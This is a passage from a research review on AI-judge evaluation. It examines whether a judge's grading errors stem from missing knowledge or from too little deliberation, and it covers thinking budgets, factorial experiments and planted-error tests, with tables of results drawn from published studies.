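More elaborate methods can bring in outside information. *MCTS-Judge* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) split the grading of a program into smaller checks and used a tree search to explore different sequences of them. On 100 competition-level programming tasks, this raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B, a small model for code, from 41% to 80%. But a larger model, GPT-4o, had written test cases for each task beforehand, and the search favored lines of reasoning whose verdicts agreed with those tests. The small judge therefore benefited from information from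 GPT-4o as well as from its own extra thinking.

### Small judges with thinking on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B, three small models that can run with thinking on or off. The models chose the better of two answers in RewardBench, which has answer pairs on ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning (mostly code, with some mathematics). Each model judged every pair in both orders.

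Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 points for all three models. The table gives the results for the 4B model, with averages calculated from the four categories. Compute is relative to the judge without thinking.

| Condition | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |
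| No thinking, several verdicts combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| No thinking, with a reference | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| No thinking, with a rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3 |

The paper's headline figure of less than twice the compute is an average over categories. On reasoning pairs, thinking used 2.5 times as much compute for the 4B model and 4.3 times as much for the 0.6B model, compared with the 0.6B model's overall average of 2.2. The ratios are also low because the total includes processing the question and both answers, which takes the same compute with or without thinking.

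Thinking appears to help the judge more than a reference answer does, but the references came from another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jayarao and colleagues describe them as high-quality but report no check against known answers. A wrong reference can mislead a judge, and a chat question has many good answers that look nothing like the reference. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the judge already had the facts it needed, because human-checked references might have helped more than thinking did.

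On safety, the judges seem to have erred because they applied a different standard from the one behind the labels, rather than because they lacked facts or reasoned too hastily. Thinking longer did not reveal that standard to them. A rubric explaining what counts as a proper refusal raised the 4B model's accuracy by 11 points, while thinking raised it by less than 4. For the 1.7B model, the rubric added 13 points and thinking added 0.1.

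Some of the gain from thinking may also reflect less position bias. When the two answers swapped places, the 4B judge kept its verdict on 76.4% of reasoning pairs without thinking and 96.4% with it. A judge that changes its verdict after the swap is right in one order and wrong in the other, so such pairs would account for about 12 points of the error rate without thinking and 2 points with it. That 10-point difference is roughly half of the 19-point gain. The estimate is rough because the consistency scores come from a sample of RewardBench. The judge may also have relied on position only when it hadn't worked out which answer was right, in which case the underlying problem was too little thinking.

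Jayarao and colleagues also compared the two modes item by item. On hard chat items, thinking corrected 22.5% of all verdicts and changed 4.0% from right to wrong. Both modes sample their words at random, so some of these verdicts would have changed if the team had run the same mode twice. Repeating the no-thinking condition would have shown how many. The comparison also implies that the judge was 81.6% accurate on reasoning items without thinking, but the main results give 77.1%.

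### Checking a solution one step at a time

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, a paper from March 2025, compares two ways a judge can use the same amount of computation. It tests them on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems in which people have marked the first mistake, if there is one. The judge has to find that mistake or report that there is none. Its score, called F1, falls if it misses a mistake, puts it in the wrong place or reports one in a correct solution.

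In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), each judge first read the whole solution once. It then either did this eight times and took a vote, or checked each step in a separate call. The solutions average 7.56 steps, so the two methods use about the same amount of compute. The last column shows the results of combining them, which takes roughly 60 calls per solution.

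| Judge | One pass | Vote of eight | Each step separately | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

The judges received no new facts, so they could have avoided many of their errors with what they already knew. Step-by-step checking worked better than voting for all four judges, so an experimenter who used only votes would have underestimated how many errors more thinking could correct.

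The gains varied by problem set. Checking each step raised the 32B DeepSeek judge's score from 67.7 to 75.0 on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets for that judge, but lowered it from 83.9 to 80.3 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. One possible reason is that each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. A judge that wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps will reject about 15% of correct eight-step solutions (1 − 0.98⁸). In a second experiment, judges working step by step passed few wrong answers but failed more correct ones than judges that graded the whole answer at once. Some of the effect of step-by-step checking therefore comes from making judges stricter.

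The judge also sees only part of the solution at a time. When it checks the third step, for example, it has only the problem and the first three steps. This may keep a confident conclusion from influencing it, but it also hides any later correction.

The researchers limited the study to mathematics and code, partly because those fields suit reasoning models. A line of algebra already contains much of what a judge needs to check it. Checking an answer about lease accounting depends more on rules the judge has to know already, so extra thinking could help less there.

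### Gains in mathematics, little change on facts

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of subjects. They ran Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B with thinking on and off on RewardBench, its successor RewardBench 2, and JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs. Relative to the extra computation, thinking improved accuracy most in mathematics and code. Accuracy on knowledge and safety changed little and sometimes fell.

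Thinking raised overall accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B model and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B model. The overhead looks much higher than in Jayarao and colleagues' study because Zhang and colleagues counted tokens. The 4B and 8B models used about 6 times as many tokens with thinking as without, and the 1.7B model used about 19 times as many.

The condition without thinking still involved a little reasoning, because its prompt included an instruction to write a short explanation before the verdict. The experiment therefore compares a little reasoning with a lot. The prompts for the two modes were otherwise the same, and so was the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. Jayarao and colleagues had also kept the prompt the same, but they used the developer's recommended sampling settings for each mode.

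Two of the published examples show how thinking can help or harm. In one, the judge had to count the factors of 7 in the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 50. Without thinking, it preferred the more detailed solution, even though that solution miscounted the contribution of 49. With thinking, it did the count itself and got eight, with one factor from each of the seven multiples of 7 and an extra one from 49, which is 7 × 7.

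The case where thinking made the verdict worse was a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. Without thinking, the judge considered three of the options correct and chose the right answer partly because it was more detailed. With thinking, it focused on the option about a particular tuning fork and chose the wrong answer. But the first verdict also rested on weak reasons, and a judge that didn't know which option was right could go wrong with or without thinking.

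Some of this harm could be predicted and avoided. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program, a router, to decide from the text of each item whether to use the thinking judge. In one test, the thinking judge was correct 79.9% of the time when it graded every item. When the router chose between it and a faster judge, accuracy was 80.9%, with about 70% as many tokens. The two judges were separately trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so they may have differed in more than how long they thought. Asking the judge whether it needed to think didn't help, because the Qwen3 models answered yes more than 99% of the time.

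All the judges in these three studies are small or fairly old. Zhang and colleagues found that the room for improvement shrank as models grew, so a large current judge may gain less.

### A question's category and an error's cause

If thinking helps with mathematics but not with knowledge questions, an experimenter might attribute every error in mathematics to too little deliberation and every error on a knowledge question to missing knowledge. JudgeBench seems suited to this shortcut because it divides its pairs into knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

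Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built each pair in *JudgeBench* from one correct and one incorrect answer by the same model. They tested o3-mini, an OpenAI model with three effort levels, and counted a correct verdict only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. The table converts their percentages into the number of pairs judged correctly.

| Category | Pairs | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
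|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 97 | 96 | 104 |
| Reasoning | 98 | 68 | 85 | 88 |
| Mathematics | 56 | 47 | 48 | 49 |
| Code | 42 | 35 | 39 | 42 |

The judge improved on reasoning and code, as the shortcut would predict. But it improved by only two pairs (3.6 percentage points) on mathematics, compared with seven pairs (4.5 points) on knowledge. Changes this small could easily be chance. Taken at face value, they would suggest that the mathematics errors were more often due to missing knowledge than the knowledge errors were.

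GPT-4o showed a similar pattern with a different kind of extra thinking. When it had to write its own answer before comparing the candidates, its accuracy was 6.5 points higher on knowledge and 6.1 points higher on reasoning than when it only named the better candidate. Its accuracy on code was 2.4 points lower, a difference of one pair.

This is partly because many questions labeled "knowledge" also need a good deal of inference. The knowledge pairs come from MMLU-Pro, a set of university-level exam questions in 14 subjects. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) notes that these questions demand a lot of reasoning and that their categories include mathematics and physics. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) reports that reasoning step by step raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 19.1% on these questions, compared with 1.5% on the older MMLU set.

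For the main set, Tan and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o and kept only the questions it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly. This removed the questions it always got wrong, where it was most likely to lack the necessary fact. The remaining knowledge pairs therefore poorly represent errors caused by complete ignorance, at least for GPT-4o.

Legal tests have the same problem. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models*, criticize them for mixing recall, such as stating an article of the criminal code, with inference, such as deciding whether a defendant is liable. Any such scheme would probably class the lease question as knowledge, but a judge can get it wrong by miscounting the months. Conversely, a judge can misgrade a mathematics answer because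 it doesn't know a theorem.

Category averages can help a developer decide which categories justify paying for more thinking, but they can't show whether a particular error came from missing knowledge or too little deliberation, because every category contains both kinds of error.

### When more thinking corrects a verdict

If a judge corrects its verdict after thinking longer, the error was not knowledge-bound under the definition used here, because more thinking alone was enough. But the judge may not have recalled the relevant knowledge at first. Thinking can help a model recall stored facts, and *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt that asks models to think step by step for this purpose. If a judge recalls the low-value exemption only after a page of reasoning, its error is the type that either more thinking or supplied knowledge can correct.

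Thinking can also make up for a fact the judge never learned. Legendre's formula gives the number of times 7 appears as a factor in the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. A judge that has never seen the formula can list the multiples of 7 up to 49 and count the factors of 7 in each. But it can't derive an accounting exemption from the dates and payments in the question, because the exemption was a decision by the people who wrote the standard.

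Finally, the gain may come from less bias or from chance. If a judge passes a wrong answer in half of its runs, a single longer run will appear to correct the error about half the time, even if the extra thinking has no effect. Experimenters should compare the share of correct verdicts over many runs at each thinking budget.

### When more thinking changes nothing

A judge that makes the same error after thinking longer may lack knowledge, but there are at least four other explanations.

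The judges may already have reasoned enough on the smaller budget. Zhang and colleagues' judges explained themselves briefly even with thinking off, and Tan and colleagues' judges wrote their own answers at every effort level. These steps may have prevented many of the errors that thinking can prevent, so that most of the remaining errors were ones it can't. This could help explain why step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's own scores on MMLU-Pro so much, while longer thinking did little for Zhang and colleagues' judges on pairs from the same source.

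A judge with more room to think may still repeat its mistake. If it assumes at the start that the lease covers all of 2023, it can use thousands of tokens checking the division of $21,000 by two and never return to the dates. Combining several verdicts made without thinking raised the 4B Qwen3 model's score by less than one point, while a single verdict with thinking raised it by more than ten. An experimenter who tested only the combined verdicts would have concluded that thinking hardly mattered.

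The extra budget may also go unused, because a higher effort level or token limit permits more thinking but doesn't force it. o3-mini judged 97 knowledge pairs correctly at low effort and 96 at medium effort. Tan and colleagues report no token counts for these runs, so it is unclear whether the model thought longer without benefit or hardly thought longer at all. The amount of thinking varies greatly even within one setting. In one part of Zhang and colleagues' experiment, turning thinking on multiplied token use by 11.2 on one collection of questions and by 3.4 on another.

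Lastly, a model may be too weak to benefit from more time to think. On hard chat pairs, thinking raised accuracy by 2 points for Qwen3 0.6B, 14 for the 1.7B model and 19 for the 4B model. The larger models' gains show that thinking could help on these pairs, so the smallest model may have lacked facts that the others had, or the ability to reason its way to a verdict. On reasoning tasks, the smallest model also failed to give a verdict in the required format 13.9% of the time with thinking and 7.5% without.

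### Several budgets and a record of tokens

Comparing two token limits can miss the point where thinking starts to help. Bulut's two small models, for example, looked similar at the lowest limit and very different at the highest.

A better experiment runs the judge on the same items several times at each of four or five thinking budgets. For each attempt, the experimenter records the verdict, the number of tokens used and whether the judge finished. The interpretation of the accuracy curve depends on these token counts.

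| Accuracy as the budget rises | Tokens used | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises, then levels off | Rise | More thinking corrects some errors, up to the point where the curve flattens |
| Rises | Rise, with many unfinished attempts at low budgets | Some or all of the gain may come from attempts that now finish |
| Stays flat | Rise | This kind of thinking does not help |
| Stays flat | Stay flat | The judge did not use the extra budget, so the result says little |
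| Falls | Rise | Longer thinking introduces new mistakes |

Suppose a judge correctly rejects the $10,500 answer in one of ten runs with 500 tokens, four with 2,000 and nine with 8,000. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a steady rise. If the judge wrongly rejects the $7,875 answer in all ten runs at every budget, even though it uses sixteen times as many tokens at the highest budget as at the lowest, missing knowledge becomes a more likely explanation. But a fixed false belief, a bias or a different grading standard would produce the same result.

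The experimenter has to compare the judge's results on the same item under different thinking budgets. Within one budget, a judge may well think longest about the hardest items, so its longest attempts could be its least accurate even if thinking helps. Averaging over items can also hide the effect of extra thinking, because gains on some items can cancel losses on others.

A rising curve could mean that the judge recalled a fact or that it took more care with facts it had already recalled. To find out which, the experimenter can repeat the separate question about the exemption at each budget. If the judge can state the exemption only with 2,000 tokens or more, and its verdicts on the lease improve at the same point, better recall probably explains the gain. If it can state the exemption with 500 tokens, the later improvement probably came from something else, such as counting the months.

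## What is learned by varying facts and thinking together?

An experiment that adds only facts, or only thinking time, misses the errors that need both to correct. If it adds only facts, it also can't show whether more thinking would have corrected the same errors. To find out, an experimenter has to use what statisticians call a factorial design, testing extra facts and extra thinking time separately and together on the same candidate answers.

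### Four conditions on the same items

The simplest version has four conditions. For the lease, they might be:

| Condition | What the judge sees | Token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The question and the candidate answer | 500 |
| Facts | The same, plus the IFRS 16 exemptions | 500 |
| Thinking | The question and the candidate answer | 8,000 |
| Both | The same, plus the IFRS 16 exemptions | 8,000 |

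The model, the grading instructions and the candidate answers stay the same throughout. As a control, the two conditions without the exemptions should include irrelevant text of the same length.

The judge's accuracy in the four conditions gives three quantities:

- effect of facts = accuracy with facts − accuracy with neither
- effect of thinking = accuracy with thinking − accuracy with neither
- interaction = accuracy with both − accuracy with facts − accuracy with thinking + accuracy with neither

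The interaction is the amount by which one remedy's effect changes when the other is present. Suppose a judge is 60% accurate with neither remedy, 70% with facts alone, 65% with thinking alone and 85% with both. Thinking adds 5 points without the facts and 15 with them, so the interaction is +10. If accuracy with both were 72%, thinking would add 2 points with the facts, and the interaction would be −3.

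### One hundred invented errors

An invented example shows how much these totals leave undetermined. A judge makes 100 errors without added facts or extra thinking. Adding facts corrects 50 of them, extra thinking corrects 30, and both together correct 70. In this example, the combination corrects every error that either remedy corrects alone.

The two remedies make 80 corrections between them when tried separately, but together they correct only 70 errors. At least 10 errors must therefore respond to either remedy. The number can't exceed 30, because thinking corrects only 30 errors in all. Once that number is known, the others follow:

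| Response type | Smallest overlap | Middle case | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Thinking only | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Either | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Both needed | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Neither | 30 | 30 | 30 |

All three columns produce the same totals of 50, 30 and 70, but the first has 20 deliberation-bound errors and the last has none.

The interaction, here 70 − 50 − 30 = −10, equals the number of errors that need both remedies minus the number that either remedy alone would fix. It gives only the difference between these numbers, so an interaction of zero could mean that there are no errors of either type or 25 of each.

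The totals show that adding thinking to the facts corrects another 20 errors in every column, which is enough for a developer who only wants to know which remedies to use. To learn why the judge erred, a researcher has to record the verdict on each item in all four conditions. For example, if the judge rejects a correct answer of $7,875 with neither remedy and with thinking alone, but accepts it with facts alone and with both, that error belongs in the "facts only" row.

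Recording the result for each item also tests the assumption that combining facts and thinking doesn't undo corrections. If it can, the totals are even less informative, and the number of errors that no condition corrects could be anything from 0 to 30.

### Credit depends on the order

The number of corrections credited to each remedy depends on which one is added first. In the invented example, the facts and thinking together produce 70 corrections. An experimenter who adds the facts first credits them with 50 and thinking with the other 20, while one who adds thinking first credits it with 30 and the facts with 40.

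A common compromise is to average each remedy's corrections over the two orders. This credits facts with (50 + 40) / 2 = 45 corrections and thinking with (20 + 30) / 2 = 25. Game theorists call such an average over all orders the Shapley value. The two credits add up to the total of 70 corrections and don't depend on which remedy came first.

But the average doesn't count causes, because it splits every "either" error and every "both needed" error equally between facts and thinking. It therefore assigns 45 errors to facts and 25 to thinking in all three columns of the table, even though at most 40 errors can be corrected only by facts and at most 20 only by thinking.

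The credit a factor receives also depends on what else the experimenter varies. In a factorial experiment on 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues varied whether the judge saw the question, whether it saw the source text, and whether it had a list of requirements. They used Shapley values to divide the gain in errors found among these three factors. For the language-model judge, the source text received the whole gain, an increase of 0.322 in the share of errors found.

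They had also varied a fourth factor, whether the judge was a language model or a simpler program that checks claims against a source. Including it lowered the source's credit to 0.105, and the choice of judge received 0.181. The source was as useful to the language model as before, but the simpler program called every claim unsupported when it had no source. It therefore found every error without the source, so adding the source could not raise its score. It also made 9.45 false complaints per error-free answer.

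### Errors that correct themselves

Some errors disappear when the experimenter reruns the judge without changing anything. Suppose a judge gets an item wrong in 60% of its runs. If the experimenter sees an error and runs the judge again in the same way, the second verdict will be right 40% of the time.

The effect on a factorial experiment can be severe. Suppose that all 100 baseline errors are of this kind and that neither remedy does anything. Each of the other three conditions will still "correct" about 40 errors. If the runs are independent, the item-level results will look like this on average:

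| Apparent response type | Number of errors |
|---|---|
| Facts only | 10 |
| Thinking only | 10 |
| Either | 6 |
| Both needed | 14 |
| Neither | 22 |
| The combination undoes a correction | 38 |

The last row gives reason to doubt the apparent finding in the first five. A real remedy should seldom produce so many cases in which the combination fails where one part of it succeeded alone.

A rerun control, a fifth condition that repeats the first with nothing changed, measures how many errors are corrected by chance. If adding facts corrects 50 of 100 errors and a plain rerun corrects 40, the facts account for only about 10 of the 50 corrections.

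To classify single items, the experimenter needs several runs in every condition. An item that the judge gets right in 4 of 10 runs with neither the facts nor extra thinking, and in 9 of 10 with the facts, probably did respond to the facts. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate, since a judge with a true success rate of 40% on an item will get it right two to six times in about 90% of such experiments. The experimenter should also select the errors from one set of runs and measure the baseline rate on a fresh set, because otherwise the selection favors items on which the judge happened to be unlucky.

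### Help can spoil a correct verdict

An experiment that retests only the judge's baseline errors can find improvements, but it misses any correct verdicts that the added facts make wrong. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers and gets 100 wrong. Supplying facts corrects 50 of these errors but also makes 5% of the 900 correct verdicts wrong, which is 45. Accuracy rises from 90.0% to 90.5%. If the experimenter had retested only the 100 errors, the facts would seem to have halved the judge's error rate.

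In the lease example, a judge that is told about the exemption but given little time to deliberate can accept the wrong answer of $10,500, which it had rejected before. If it is also given more time, it takes the April start into account and rejects the answer again. An experimenter who tests only the items the judge first graded incorrectly will miss both changes.

In Kumar and colleagues' data, the judge found 173 errors with the source text that it had missed without it, but missed 25 that it had found without it. These counts use their more generous method of matching complaints to errors. Some of the changes may be due to chance, which is a second reason to include every item. Over the whole set, chance corrections and chance mistakes tend to cancel, so they don't bias the difference in total accuracy the way they bias a count of corrected errors.

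### Taiwanese exams, with and without the key

The closest real case is the exam-grading experiment in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026). Its six judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, and Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-sized Anthropic model, each run at low, medium and high effort. They graded answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations also wrote the answers, and Lin added a sheet of official answers and a blank sheet.

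In the main study, the judges had each question's full rubric, meaning the official answer and the grading criteria where the examiners had published them. With this rubric, changing a judge's effort moved the average mark it gave by at most 0.006 of full marks. Effort mattered much more for the writers, at least for Luna, whose answers earned 0.790 at low effort and 0.934 at high.

An average score can stay steady because increases and decreases in individual scores cancel out. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 graded proofs on a scale of 0 to 7. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3 overscored weak proofs by 1.7 points on average and gave strong proofs 0.8 points less than it did with that material. Lin's judges were steadier on individual answers too. When Lin replaced the two high-effort judges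 with the two low-effort ones, an answer's score changed by 0.019 on average, and by 0.167 at most.

Lin then took twelve of the questions and removed the rubric in two stages. The table reports reliability as the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges. The last column covers only the five questions that clearly separated the writers. It gives the median spread between the writers' scores as a share of the spread with the full rubric.

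| What the judges had | Reliability | Rise in mean score | Spread between writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 0.016 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | 0.074 | 68% |

Removing the criteria changed little. Removing the key as well made the judges more generous and less consistent, and effort began to matter. Lin measured how far each judge's scores drifted from the judges' consensus under the full rubric. Without the key, Luna's drift fell from 0.143 at low effort to 0.114 at high effort, a drop about twice as steep as when the judges had the key. Thinking therefore helped more when the key was missing, as expected, but it did not replace the key, since high effort removed only a fifth of the drift.

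Even that fifth may overstate the benefit, because high effort also made Luna more consistent. When it regraded the same answer with the full rubric, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.080 at low effort and 0.038 at high effort. A judge whose scores fluctuate less will stray less from any fixed standard, even if its average judgment is no better.

The most suggestive result is that removing the key affected some questions much more than others. Without it, the spread of scores was 108% of what it had been with the key for a mathematics question, and 102% for a civics question. Lin explains that a judge can work out the answers to these two questions for itself. On questions whose answers it can check only against the key, the spread fell to between 30% and 36%. We would expect this pattern if judges can make up for a missing key by thinking, but only when they can work out the answer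 themselves. However, the low figures apparently come from just two questions. Spread also doesn't measure accuracy, since a judge can give six answers very different scores and still rank them wrongly.

The experiment has other limits:

- Twelve questions are few, and three of them never had an official answer to remove.
- Each judge graded each answer only once in the conditions without the full rubric. Single gradings can go badly wrong. In the main study, three gradings of official answers came out as zero, and each time the same judge gave full marks on its other two attempts.
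- No human examiner marked the answers. The consensus stands in for the truth, so a judge that improved on the consensus would count as drifting from it.
- A key supplies the finished answer along with the facts, so its removal doesn't isolate missing knowledge.

The official answers should earn full marks by definition, so grading them provides one check that doesn't depend on the consensus. Their average score was 0.990 in the main study and fell to 0.957 without the key. Lin also had larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, grade with the full rubric, and they did no better than the smaller ones. Lin did not test the larger models without the key, where their greater knowledge would have been most likely to matter.

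### When the facts leave nothing for thinking to correct

A negative interaction can arise simply because accuracy can't exceed 100%. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked standard and reasoning models to rate 6,137 political claims on the six-point scale of PolitiFact, a fact-checking site. Each model rated the claims with and without summaries of PolitiFact's articles.

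| Models (standard, reasoning) | Standard | Reasoning | Standard with summaries | Reasoning with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 27% | 42% | 86% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 31% | 85% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 32% | 32% | 84% | 84% |

For the OpenAI models, the interaction is 87 − 86 − 42 + 27 = −14 points, but this is weak evidence that the summaries and the reasoning corrected many of the same errors. GPT-4o with summaries had only 14 points left to gain, less than the 15-point gap between o1 and GPT-4o without summaries. The summaries also stated PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could copy the answer whatever the cause of its error. The reasoning models differ from the standard ones in other ways besides how long they think, so the 15-point gap is not purely an effect of thinking.

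DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is access to the right information, not reasoning over it. In their results, giving a model a summary that includes the verdict helps far more than using a reasoning model. But no condition supplied the evidence without the verdict, so the results can't show that the models lacked only facts. To measure an interaction between facts and deliberation, an experimenter should supply premises and choose items hard enough that the judge still makes many errors when given those premises.

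### A weak test of thinking

Other studies vary both information and a form of extra computation that may not add much thought. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested models on 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The models graded with or without a reference solution and marking scheme, and either once or sixteen times with a vote. The researchers measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

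When the models graded by a vote of sixteen attempts, the reference material raised their agreement with the human grades by 0.06 on average. The best model reached 0.53 without the material, and none passed 0.70 with it, while two human experts agreed at 0.76. With the material, voting improved on a single attempt by only about 5%. But Ospanov and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0.1, which makes repeated attempts nearly alike, and most of the models were already reasoning at length. The small gain from voting is therefore weak evidence about what a larger thinking budget would do.

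The averages also hide the fact that GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed better with the human graders without the reference material. Ospanov and colleagues looked into this and found that the smaller models often failed to follow the reference solution and invented content. Such judges may benefit from the facts only if they have more capacity to process them, but the experiment did not test this.

In *RubricBench* (2026), the information is a list of grading criteria written by people or by a model. Repeatedly refining the model-written criteria did not help Gemini-3-Flash, which scored 58.0%, 58.6% and 58.2% as the number of refinement steps grew. With human-written criteria, its accuracy rose from 75.4% with two criteria to 85.3% with eight. *RubricBench* presents this as evidence that extra computation helps when the criteria are sound. But a judge with eight criteria has both more information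 and more checking to do than a judge with two. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to keep the criteria fixed and vary only the time the judge spends on them.

Thinking can also change how much a model relies on the information it is given. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) studied a related task in which a DeepSeek model approved or refused 34 fictional cases after seeing similar past ones. The recorded outcomes of the past cases shifted its approval rate by 55.1 percentage points without thinking and 37.5 points with it. This 17.6-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but part of it may come from a lower starting point, because thinking also reduced the approval rate from 54.4% to 25.0% when the model saw no past cases.

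### Missing findings in clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a complete two-by-two experiment on judges that check medical records. Doctors increasingly use AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. The experiment tested whether a judge that reads the transcript and the note can tell when the note leaves something out. It measured the probability that the judge scores a note with an omission lower than the same note without the omission, counting ties as half. As with AUC, 0.5 is chance.

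On 131 such pairs, they varied the judge's reasoning effort and whether it had a checked list of the facts established in the transcript. The lists averaged about 38 facts.

| | No reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| List of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |

The interaction is 0.699 − 0.634 − 0.670 + 0.570 = −0.035, so the two remedies seem to overlap a little. Each one's share of the improvement again depends on which comes first. If the list comes first, it accounts for 0.064 of the improvement and thinking for 0.065. If thinking comes first, it accounts for 0.100 and the list for only 0.029.

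All of these findings are uncertain because results vary between runs. Fox and colleagues ran the condition with neither remedy three times and got results from 0.508 to 0.603, a range more than twice the size of the interaction. They ran each condition with the list only once, and the 95% interval for the effect of thinking when the list is provided runs from −0.016 to 0.145.

Every fact on the list comes from the transcript, which the judge already has, so the list also doesn't supply missing knowledge in the usual sense. It saves the judge the work of finding the facts and deciding which ones to check, which replaces some deliberation. One would therefore expect its effect to overlap with that of a larger reasoning budget. To test for missing knowledge, the experimenter would have to supply something the transcript lacks, such as the medical reason a certain finding belongs in the note.

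The effect of thinking also depended on the prompt. High effort raised the score by 0.123 with a prompt that told the judge to list the transcript's facts and check each one, but by only 0.013 with another prompt designed to catch omissions. A researcher who tested only one prompt could conclude that thinking helps a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which prompt they chose.

Even with both remedies, the judge did worse than a system that asked a separate yes-or-no question about each fact on a similar list, which scored 0.786 without any reasoning effort. A different procedure could therefore catch some of the omissions that the judge missed in all four conditions. In a factorial experiment, "neither" means only that the particular facts and thinking budget tested did not help.

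Fox and colleagues report totals for the four conditions, and these allow the same range of possible splits as the invented example. But they have released all their judgments, so other researchers could match the verdicts pair by pair and count how many omissions the judge caught with the list only, with thinking only, with either one alone, or only with both.

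## Can errors be planted so that their cause is known in advance?

The experiments so far start with the errors a judge happens to make and then look for the cause. An experimenter can instead plant an error by changing one thing in a correct answer, then see whether the judge notices. The experimenter then knows in advance what the judge needs to catch the error. Catching a false fact requires knowing the true one, while catching an invalid step only requires reasoning through the premises if the prompt states them all.

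### One argument, spoiled in two ways

Suppose the question is whether IFRS 16 counts a company's 15-month van lease as a short-term lease. A correct answer takes three lines, and an experimenter can plant an error in it in two ways.

| | Correct answer | False fact | Invalid step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | A short-term lease lasts at most 12 months | A short-term lease lasts at most 18 months | A short-term lease lasts at most 12 months |
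| Lease | The van lease lasts 15 months | The van lease lasts 15 months | The van lease lasts 15 months |
| Conclusion | So it is not short-term | So it is short-term | So it is short-term |
| The prompt states | The length of the lease, with or without the rule | The length of the lease only | The length of the lease and the rule |

Both flawed answers reach the same wrong conclusion in almost the same words. One reasons validly from a false fact, so a judge can't fault it without knowing the 12-month limit. The other contains an invalid step, which a judge can catch just by comparing 15 with 12. A real test would need a harder step, since hardly any judge would miss this one. The judge should also grade the correct answer under both prompts, because a judge that marks every answer wrong would otherwise get a perfect score.

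If a judge passes the false fact but rejects the invalid step, it may not know the limit, or it may know the limit but not have checked the fact against it, just as GPT-4 misgraded problems it could solve. To tell which, the experimenter still has to ask the judge for the limit separately, or add it to the prompt and see whether the verdict changes.

### Twenty-two kinds of planted error

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large test of this kind. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts, then rewrote its answers to include 22 kinds of error, and students checked the results. This produced 1,884 answers with errors and 516 with harmless changes such as paraphrases.

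The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo, now as the judge, missed the errors. In the first two columns of results, a miss means the altered answer got the same score as the original. In the last column, the judge had the original answer as a reference, and a miss means it gave the altered answer full marks.

| Type of error | Examples | Score only | Score and explanation | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
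| Facts | Wrong name or number, negated fact, deleted fact | 67% | 54% | 11% |
| Reasoning | Wrong sum, unit or formula, miscopied number | 22% | 25% | 4% |
| Instructions | Doing too much or too little, ignoring the format | 71% | 57% | 49% |
| Long-form writing | Spelling, grammar, order of events, coherence | 73% | 57% | 26% |

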